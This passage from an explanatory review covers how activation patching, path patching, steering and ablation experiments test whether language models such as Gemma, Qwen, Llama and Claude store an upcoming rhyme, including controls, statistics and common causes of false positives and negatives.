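
For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added those for another rhyme at 7 times their usual strength. They found these settings by trial and error. Suppression matters because the original features otherwise compete with the injected ones. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, measured how an intervention of this kind changed attention in a small Gemma model. The change in the most affected head was 13 times larger when the original rhyme was also suppressed than when the new one was only injected. This figure measures attention on a single prompt, so it doesn't show how much more often the written word would change.

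### Isolating one route with path patching

If patching the line break changes the rhyme, the output depends on information there, but the experiment doesn't show how that information arrived. Path patching tests one route at a time. Ma and Rui wanted to know whether a few attention heads carry the rhyme from "fright" to the line break, and ran the model twice:

1. In the first run, they replaced the activation at "fright" with the one from "fear" and saved what the selected heads wrote at the line break.
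2. In the second run, they left "fright" as it was and inserted only the saved head outputs at the line break.

In the second run, the new rhyme can affect the rest of the text only through those heads' outputs. If the second line still ends in the new rhyme, the route from "fright" through the heads to the line break is enough to change the line's ending.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a stricter version, which freezes the other attention heads during the first run so that information can't pass through them indirectly. Ma and Rui don't mention doing this, so some of the rhyme information could have reached the selected heads through the comma after "fright". This indirect route is probably unimportant, since patching the comma itself had almost no effect.

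In Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, the same idea becomes a general test of an explanation. The experimenter lists the paths that supposedly matter, gives them the original input, and gives every other path a different input. If the list is complete, the output should not change. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output) / (average change when every path gets the different input)

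An initial account of how a two-layer transformer continues repeated phrases scored 28.2%. A revised version, which added paths the first had left out, scored 48.6%.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Injection tests whether some content is *sufficient* to move the output while the rest of the run stays as it was. Removal tests whether the content is *necessary* for the original output. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example that the two can give different answers. Suppose that the rhyme is stored both at "fright" and at the line break:

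| How later computation uses the two copies | Restore one copy in a run that has neither | Remove one copy from a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | The rhyme returns | The rhyme survives |
| Both copies are needed | The rhyme stays missing | The rhyme fails |

In the first row, an experimenter who removes only one copy at a time will conclude that neither matters. Maar and colleagues saw something like this when they stopped later positions in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the end of the first line. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to the last word or the line break alone, but not when they blocked both.

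Patching activations from a "fear" prompt into a "fright" prompt both removes the original content and inserts new content. If the new rhyme appears, the inserted content was sufficient to produce it. If the old rhyme merely disappears, the original content may have been necessary, or the patch may have disrupted the model. When the patch is at the line break, the word "fright" is still in the prompt, so the patch also has to override that word's influence to produce the new rhyme.

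In Srivastav's experiments with a small Qwen model, successful steering at one layer did not mean that the model depended on the steered direction there. Given Chinese prompts, the model wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Steering its activations towards English at layer 18 of 24 cut this to 0.3%. Ablating the language direction at early and middle layers left it at 89%, while ablating it at the last layer cut it to 17.6%. Perhaps later layers restore the ablated information from other positions.

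According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), patching identifies components that are sufficient to control the output, but others may work equally well. Testing both injection and removal gives better evidence of whether the model normally relies on a component. Ma and Rui note a related limit of their own positive result, which doesn't establish whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when someone has inserted a new rhyme there.

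### Where to intervene, and how strongly

A test of stored future output should change the activations at a position well before that output, and preferably at no other position. If the experimenter adds a vector at every position while the model writes, the vector can directly raise the probability of the target word at the point where it is due. To find out which position matters, researchers repeat the intervention at each one. Jacopin injected the word "around" at each of 31 positions in an unfinished poem. The word's probability was about 0.46 when the injection was at the last position and practically zero otherwise. But the rhyming word was due immediately after that position, so the experiment provides little evidence about information stored far in advance.

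The choice of layer matters because attention heads in later layers read the changed activation, whereas heads in earlier layers have already read the original. A head in a later layer may also copy the original information from "fright" back into the changed position. Patching the position at all layers avoids both problems and is useful for judging whether the position matters, although it can't show at which layer. At the last position of a prompt, patching all layers also guarantees that the next token will be the donor's, so only the words after that token are informative.

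It is best to test an intervention at a range of strengths. In Jacopin's experiments on factual recall, the effect of small pushes faded within one or two layers, and only pushes longer than about 1.2 times the difference between the two prompts' activations had a lasting effect. An experimenter who tried only a weak push could miss an effect like this. With rhymes, the effect on attention grew steadily with strength until it levelled off at about 15 times. At high strengths, the model in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) stopped giving answers the experimenters could read, so they had to cut most of their strength sweeps short.

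When researchers compare two directions, they need to push equally hard along both. Srivastav reports the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. But the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than others, so changes of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead adjust each push until it changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences by the same average amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They note that pushes matched this way may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

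As with probes, reporting the best result from many layers, positions and strengths exaggerates the effect unless the experimenter measures it again on new prompts.

### Target rate, controls and coherence

The *target rate* is the share of altered runs that produce the intended output. For a patch from "fear", that is a second line that rhymes with "fear". A looser measure counts *any change* from the original output, but only the target rate shows that the output followed the inserted content. Hanna and Ameisen report both for an experiment in which models continued a story with a new animal. Patching from a prompt that had led to a different animal produced that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, but changed the original animal in up to almost 30%.

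Even the target rate needs a baseline. An unaltered model may sometimes produce the target by chance. It may also fail to produce the target when asked for it directly, so a steered rate of 50% is impressive in a model that normally rhymes 60% of the time. For yes-or-no answers, any changed answer counts as the target. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that random guessing would flip half the answers in a balanced set.

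Control interventions measure how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model:

| Control intervention | Explanation it rules out if it has no effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the activation with zeros | Losing the original information is enough to produce the target |
| Patch from an unrelated sentence | Any activation from another text would produce it |
| Push along a random direction of equal length | Any push of that size would produce it |
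| Change an equal number of random active features by the same factor | Changing any features that strongly would produce it |
| Patch random attention heads, or a neighbouring position | The effect has nothing to do with the chosen heads or position |

As controls, Ma and Rui patched in either zeros or activations from a sentence about the weather, and the model almost never produced the target rhyme. They report these controls only for the last word of the first line. At the line break, they patched randomly chosen heads and a control set based on the comma, and the model never produced the target rhyme in either case. A stricter control would patch in activations from a couplet with a third rhyme, because zeros and a sentence about the weather may also destroy the information that a rhyme is due.

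The effect of random interventions depends on the model and the measure. In Srivastav's Qwen model, pushing English prompts towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of equal length. In a smaller Llama model, random pushes at late layers caused some drift towards the other language. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found that directions perpendicular to the probe's also flipped a noticeable share of answers, although the probe's direction always flipped more. When the control also has an effect, the relevant result is the difference between the intervention and the control.

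Steered text can also be broken despite a high target rate. When Srivastav steered at the last layer, nearly all of Qwen's output was Chinese, but it tended to become repetitive. Srivastav detects this by counting repeated word sequences and measuring how varied the tokens are. These measures would miss a fluent sentence that makes no sense. Hanna and Ameisen had another language model judge whether each steered text was coherent, then checked a sample by hand. Applying the same check to unaltered output shows how much of the incoherence the intervention caused.

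### How many prompts, and at what cost

As an illustration, suppose an experimenter tests five prompt pairs with 20 samples each and gets target rates of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The average is 0.63. (Ma and Rui report this average and this range for their best layer at the line break, but the three middle values are invented.) There are two ways to calculate the uncertainty:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
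|---|---|---|
| Treat all 100 samples as independent | √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100) = 0.048 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
| Resample the five pairs | 0.178 / √5 = 0.080 | 0.63 ± 0.16 |

In the second row, 0.178 is the standard deviation of the five rates. Researchers draw five pairs at random, allowing repeats, and average their rates. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Ma and Rui did this 10,000 times and got an interval from 0.48 to 0.78.

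The pair is the right unit because the question is how the model would behave on other couplets. The 20 samples from one pair share the same words and donor activation, so they mostly provide information about that pair. With 2,000 samples per pair, the first method would give an interval of about ±0.01, even though the experimenter would still have tried only five couplets. The second method's interval would stay near ±0.16 if the five rates did not change. Using twenty pairs with the same spread would narrow it to about ±0.08.

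Even the wider interval is too narrow with so few pairs. The standard correction for estimating the spread from five values (the *t* distribution) would widen it to about ±0.25. Resampling also fails when every pair gives zero, because there is no variation to resample. For two smaller Gemma models, Ma and Rui report an interval from 0 to 0 at the line break. But even if 45% of all couplets responded to the patch, five chosen at random would all fail to respond about one time in twenty.

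Ma and Rui prefer patching to steering partly because it needs less data, by their estimate one to two orders of magnitude less. They patched with five pairs, but their steering vectors used activations from 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten rhymes, plus 20 more per rhyme for testing. However, Maar and colleagues found that a few examples, or even a single pair, gave a good steering vector in the most capable models they tested, so 1,000 prompts may be far more than necessary.

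Reading activations from 1,000 short prompts also takes little compute compared with generating text. Sweeping 62 layers at two positions, with 100 samples each, requires 12,400 generated lines however the experimenter alters the activations. Patching saves effort mainly by reducing the number of prompts that someone has to write and check, but using only five prompts is also why the interval is so wide. Interventions on sparse features require the most setup if no suitable transcoder exists. Maar and colleagues report that training a transcoder that spans several layers takes days on a high-end processor, even for a fairly small model.

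## How an intervention test gives a wrong verdict

An intervention test gives a false positive when the output follows the altered activation even though the model does not use the information in that activation in ordinary runs. It gives a false negative when the output stays the same even though the model does use that information.

### Damage that resembles control

A strong enough intervention will disrupt the model and change many of its answers. Guessing flips half the answers on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, so a flip rate of 40% could mean that the intervention redirected 40% of the answers, or that it made the model guess in 80% of the runs.

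The direction of the flips helps to tell a successful push from damage that leaves the model guessing. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 50 questions and "no" to another 50, and an experimenter then pushes it towards "yes" on all 100. A fully successful push changes every "no" to "yes" and leaves the other answers alone, which makes 50 flips. Random guessing flips about 25 answers in each direction, which is also about 50 in total. Damage can also make a model say "yes" to everything, so the experimenter should push towards "no" as well and check that the model then says "no".

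When the output is a word, an intervention that damages the model's computation typically removes the original word without producing the intended one. Jacopin took an unfinished poem and replaced the activation at its last token with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This lowered the logit of Gemma 2 2B's most likely next word by 9.72. Logits are scores on a logarithmic scale, so the word became about 17,000 times less likely relative to any word whose logit stayed the same. But the intended word never became the most likely one.

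### Writing the word into the scores

A transformer computes its next-token scores by multiplying the final residual stream at the latest position by a matrix with one row for each token. If an experimenter adds a vector late in the network, much of it is usually still present at this step. If that vector resembles the row for "around", it will raise the score of "around" whether or not the model represents rhymes.

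*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes activations to favor a chosen output word. To turn "is" into "are", the method finds the change in the activation that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, the best direction is the unembedding matrix's row for "are" minus its row for "is". The method needs no probe and no knowledge of how the model represents singular and plural, which makes it convenient for controlling text. But it would succeed at the last layer of any transformer, so success there doesn't show that the model uses the information being tested.

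Jacopin's main experiment shows how hard it can be to rule this out. Jacopin tried to repeat, in open models, a finding by Lindsey and colleagues about how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. The experiment injected "around" into an unfinished poem ending "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", and suppressed the features for the "-out" rhyme. The injection raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the last position. The first version of the study, from April 2026, called this position the planning site, although the rhyme word was due immediately afterwards and there was nothing left to plan.

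Jacopin's choice of features also favours direct writing. Jacopin compared the output vectors of 425,984 features with the vectors that represent words in Gemma, and kept the features whose closest match was an English word. Gemma 2 uses the same word vectors to score the next token, so this selects features that raise the score of a particular word. The "around" feature comes from layer 22 (layers are numbered 0 to 25), and the experiment added its output only in the last four layers.

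The other results fit this explanation. Of 136 combinations of poem and injected word, only 9 gave the injected word a probability of 0.1 or more, and all 9 came from rhyme groups whose features closely matched the word vectors. In 95 combinations, the probability was highest when the injection was at the last position, which Jacopin counts as successful localisation, but in at least 57 of these the highest probability was below one in a million. Injecting at earlier layers had a larger relative effect, a 160,000-fold increase at layer 16 against 610-fold at layer 25. Later layers therefore seem to amplify the injected signal, but they might do the same for any word that is about to appear.

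In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper to call the last position a "commitment site" and reported that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in these models. The study therefore offers little evidence that the models store a rhyme several words ahead. It doesn't rule this out either, because a feature that first acts in layer 22 leaves only three layers in which attention could carry the rhyme from the line break to the end of the next line.

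Jacopin also argues that once the model commits to a word, later layers cannot reverse the decision. Injecting "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength, did not lower the probability of "around", which rose slightly to 0.509. However, the experiment was still injecting "around" in those layers, so it did not test a commitment the model had made by itself. Jacopin also points out that an attention head linked to the rhyme did not respond to "back". That head could not have responded, because it is in layer 21 by Jacopin's numbering, before the layers where "back" was injected.

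Before this experiment, Jacopin had tried six other methods, none of which ever made the target word the model's first choice:

- injecting the features that were most active at the last position
- injecting the features whose output vectors best matched the target word
- combining those two criteria
- holding the selected features at a high value across several layers
- adding average differences between rhyme groups, in 2,520 trials
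- patching the whole activation, as described above

Jacopin concluded that only sparse features reveal planning in these models, though the revision limits this claim to the methods tested. But the comparison was uneven. The first six methods injected a new rhyme without suppressing the old one, and they counted as successful only if the target became the first choice. The seventh method suppressed the old rhyme and measured any rise in probability. It also chose words to fit the available features, whereas the earlier attempts started from a target word. The failure of whole-activation patching is also hard to interpret. At the last layer, such a patch forces the model to produce the donor's next word, so the result must depend on which layer Jacopin patched or on what the donor runs would have written.

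### Activating a normally silent pathway

Patching along a single direction can also change the output through a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input. The network multiplies the input by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then computes the output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

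Suppose we want to patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, unaltered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, unaltered | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third value patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the chosen direction. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to the hidden values. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third value. The difference along the direction comes from the first value, but the patch changes the output through the second value, which is always 0 in an unaltered run.

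Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary", using information about which name came first. They used DAS to train one direction for that information in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They then patched along each direction and measured the percentage of the right name's lead in score that the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

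| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the relevant later computation. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead. Both results are warning signs of a silent pathway. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream is less vulnerable because everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch.

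In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, the third value's direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure assumes that the remaining part keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov's code rescales it to length 1 and expect this to increase the discrepancy, but the output is then 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remaining part points the same way, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions with only one output. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

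Their objection about the size of the effect is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the task and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion", because they see the effect as a real property of the network that interventions ought to reveal. The effect does occur in the altered network, but that does not make it part of how the unaltered network produces its answer.

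### Activations outside their normal range

Adding a difference of means can cause a similar problem to using a direction trained by DAS. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small example network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. One unit computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄, or zero if the result is negative, and it outputs zero for every natural input. The difference between the means of classes A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to one class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which alone switches the decision to class A. For the other class B activation, adding the same vector switches the decision through a unit that class A normally uses, but a success rate would count both cases equally.

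Grant and colleagues found that in real models, steering with mean differences, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders and patching with DAS all produced activations outside the normal distribution. They mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15. Such activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they are a problem if that part activates a pathway the model does not normally use.

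Measuring how far an altered activation lies from normal ones can fail to detect the problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this measure by adding pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through an added pathway tended to leave activations closer to normal than genuine successes did. As a detector, the distance to the nearest normal activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to trigger an added pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

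Their alternative is to rerun the altered model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer largely disappears, the intervention depended on abnormal activity. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range (AUROC 0.82 or higher). In the three larger models, it worked much less well when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual (AUROC 0.39 to 0.70).

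DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it with the more detectable kind present, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. A high success rate for a trained direction is therefore weak evidence of how the model normally works.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful interventions by ordinary patching, mean differences or DAS relied heavily on abnormal activity in individual neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs, where 49 of 154 successes looked suspicious when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. Their check also detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination of neuron activity was abnormal, so it would miss nearly all such cases. These experiments tested only the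 next word, so they provide little evidence about strong injections at a line break.

### When the output stays the same

The simplest cause of a false negative is a second route to the output, such as the one directly from "fright". Changing both positions at once can reveal the kind of redundancy that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, but it doesn't show which position the model normally uses.

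A badly fitted direction can have the same result, for instance when a probe relies on low-variance directions that the model does not use. Patching the whole activation at the same position and layer helps check for this. If that changes the output as intended and patching only the direction does not, the direction is probably badly fitted.

Later layers can also make up for what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using text like that in the models' training data. Compensation was usually incomplete, but it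 varied greatly between prompts and on some it more than made up for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms that can partly compensate for removing an attention head. First, a transformer rescales the residual stream before it scores the next token. Suppose a head supplies 3 of the 10 units of support for a word, and removing it also shrinks the length of the residual stream from 10 to 8. The word's rescaled support falls from 10/10 to 7/8, a drop of 12.5% instead of 30%. Second, a few neurons normally cancel part of what the head writes, and they cancel less when the head is gone. An experimenter who looks only at the final output may therefore underestimate how much the head contributes in an ordinary run.

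Layers also correct one another without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two additions. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were especially common at line breaks, averaging 12.4 per token, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

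Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these corrections are part of why steering often needs very strong pushes. If so, a weak push at a line break could fail because the next layer cancels much of it, even if the model uses the information there. A stronger push might survive the correction, but is also more likely to take the activation outside its normal range. Testing several strengths shows where an effect begins, but that alone can't show whether the effect appears because the push overcame the correction or because the activation left its normal range.

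Some effects appear only when several components change together. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order information in the attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8. Patching a trained direction in any one head changed about 0% of the answers. Patching the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20%, and patching the layer's combined attention output changed about 48%. An experimenter who tested only one head at a time would have wrongly concluded that none mattered.

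Changing one attention head may not change the model's answer even if every head contributes to it. Suppose the right name leads by 3 points and each of four heads can shift the balance by 1 point. Changing any one head leaves the answer the same, even though changing all four always flips it. Measuring the scores as well as the final answer would reveal each head's contribution. It is therefore useful to report changes in probability even when the model never gives the target answer, as long as small changes don't count as successful control.

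### Whether the intervention changed the right thing

When an intervention fails, it helps to know whether it changed the information it targeted. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) evaluates interventions on two measures. *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how well it preserves other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to describe a probe. The paper estimates both measures with validation probes, which are trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention.

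Let δ be the distance between two sets of probabilities, calculated as half the sum of their absolute differences. Then

completeness = 1 − δ(probabilities after the intervention, intended probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities before, probabilities after)/*m*

The first formula applies to the target property and the second to a property that should not change. Here *m* is the largest possible change from the original probabilities. When an intervention is meant to remove a property with *k* possible values, it should make all the values equally probable. The distance in the first formula is then multiplied by *k*/(*k* − 1) so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1.

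For example, researchers could intervene to make the subject of "the boy with the keys locks the door" plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for the subject, completeness is 0.9. If the probability of "plural" for the other noun, "keys", falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2 and the largest possible change is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/(0.9 + 0.75), which gives a reliability of 0.82.

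Several intervention methods have been tested on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Methods that changed the target property more completely also tended to disturb a second property more, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that removed a property were much less reliable than methods that changed it to another value. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's answers, so a small effect may mean that the intervention was weak, not that the model makes little use of the property.

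A high reliability score still does not show that the model uses the information. Validation probes detect what can be decoded, so they may respond to a copy of the information that the model does not use. Khorasani and colleagues applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M and found that their method, which pushes activations directly towards higher scores for the chosen word, was more reliable than earlier methods based on probes. These measures therefore cannot rule out that an intervention only raises that word's score directly.

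### What injection cannot show about undisturbed runs

Even a complete and selective injection shows only what the model can do with the inserted information, a limit Ma and Rui acknowledge in their own result. Without the injection, that information might be absent or too weak to matter, or the model might rely on another source.

Liu and Chen note that abnormal activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, but it is a serious problem if the claim is about the model's normal mechanism. Patching in a whole activation from another natural run is less likely to cause abnormal activity than multiplying a feature by 15, but the donor activation may still never occur naturally alongside the rest of the original prompt.

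Removing the information tests its role in ordinary runs more directly. But removal was less reliable in Canby and colleagues' tests, and later layers may compensate for the loss. If the rhyme survives removal, an experimenter should check that the information is gone and then repeat the test with the route from "fright" blocked. If removal breaks the rhyme only when that route is blocked, the information at the line break may be only a backup.

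## Rhymes: whether the output follows, and from which position

Lindsey and colleagues were the first to change a rhyme by altering activations that a model had computed before it began the line. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers have since run similar tests on more than two dozen open models and one newer Claude model. The right intervention can change the rhyme in nearly all of them. In most open models, the intervention works only when applied at the rhyme word of the first line, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as changing a plan.

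### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through the model with an attribution graph, which maps how strongly the features active on one prompt raise or lower each other and the output. The features came from a 30-million-feature transcoder. According to the graph, features active at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, and they contributed to the score of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

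The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so the researchers also intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break and had the model rewrite the line, other rhymes such as "habit" became much more common. An intervention that merely damaged the model would probably have spoiled the rhyme.

They also injected words that did not rhyme. When they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". An unaltered model would hardly ever end that line with "green", so chance cannot explain the result. The injection worked even though "light" was still in the prompt for the model to rhyme with.

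The 70% is a rough figure. If each poem counts as one independent trial, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 88%. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include words that are only close in meaning to the target. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the study also doesn't report the steering strength. Without it, it is hard to judge how far the injections took the activations outside their normal range.

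Lindsey and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet to find out which position mattered. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, and measured the probability that the last word would change. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. This makes it unlikely that the "green" feature simply raised the score of the word "green", because that effect should be strongest immediately before the last word.

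The position test covers only one poem. The features that the researchers altered stand for whole words and are normally active only at the line break. The researchers didn't test changing the rhyme sound at "grab it", which might also have changed the ending. The test locates the planned word, but it doesn't show that Haiku has stopped using the original rhyme word by the time it writes the second line.

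Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some, or that Haiku may not always plan. Suppression can't show which explanation is right, because an experimenter can only suppress features that the transcoder has found.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger Anthropic model. Their method uses one language model to describe an activation in English and another to convert the description back into an activation. They train the two models together to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original.

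At the line break after "grab it", the description of Opus's activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also contained things that were not in the prompt, such as a heading that read "Foolish poetry!", so the word "rabbit" alone would be weak evidence of a plan. The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then added it at the line break only:

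*h* ← *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation, so an *α* of 0.5 means a push half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of about 50%. Even at the best strengths, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in one of the two words, and some were barely coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

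The edited description was full of mice and cheese, so the push could have made Opus more likely to write about mice in general, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that activity at the line break can influence the ending several words later, but the suppression of "rabbit" in Haiku is stronger evidence that the model had stored a particular word there.

They also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This had no effect in Opus. In Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", as long as they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned words. Results from two quite different methods therefore support the conclusion that the line break can control the ending in Haiku, and the replacement did not require an unusually long activation.

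Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have intervened on Opus at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. They tested one couplet at one layer, which gives little reason to conclude that Opus plans less than Haiku. It is also too early to assume that larger models store a rhyme more neatly at the line break.

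### Ten rhymes in 23 open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of Claude models, and training a comparable transcoder for an open model is expensive. Maar and colleagues therefore steered with differences of means, which they could compute for any open model. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For nearly all, they tested both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions.

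They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "light" or "ring", and steered between 20 ordered pairs of groups. For each pair, they added the vector at one token of the first line, either the rhyme word or the line break. They tried this on 20 first lines that they had not used to compute the vector and sampled 50 second lines for each, making 1,000 couplets per pair.

Steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the original one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the worst at rhyming even without steering. The rates are slightly inflated because Maar and colleagues report the best combination of layer and position for each pair. But steering at the rhyme word worked in the earlier layers of every model, a pattern too regular to come from selecting layers that did well by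 chance.

The effect of steering depended heavily on position. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. In these models, it worked best in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some of the original rhyme information bypasses the line break and passes directly from the unaltered rhyme word to the second line.

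Attention patterns in Gemma 2 9B support this explanation. Throughout the second line, two attention heads that respond to the steering vector attend to both the rhyme word and the line break, and hardly at all to other tokens. When the experimenter steers only the line break, these heads therefore receive the new rhyme from the line break and the old rhyme from the rhyme word.

A sparse feature in the same model behaves as expected if it stores the upcoming rhyme. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and, in couplets with that rhyme, at the line break after the first line. It is inactive at the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. Maar and colleagues checked this on 100 couplets. Steering at the first line break with the difference between this feature and one for words like "deep" produced the intended rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples from one prompt. They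 could not steer Llama 3.1 8B at the line break, and a feature for the same rhyme in that model was no more active there than on words with a different rhyme.

These observations come from a few hand-picked features, but they are what we would expect if the two models handle the line break differently. The feature in Gemma is active where steering works, and the one in Llama is inactive where steering fails.

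### Patching the line break in 14 models

Ma and Rui designed their study around the line break. They tested 14 models from three of the same families: six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma 3 and four of Llama 3, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on completions of 1,000 first lines to predict the last word of the couplet, and tested them on another 200.

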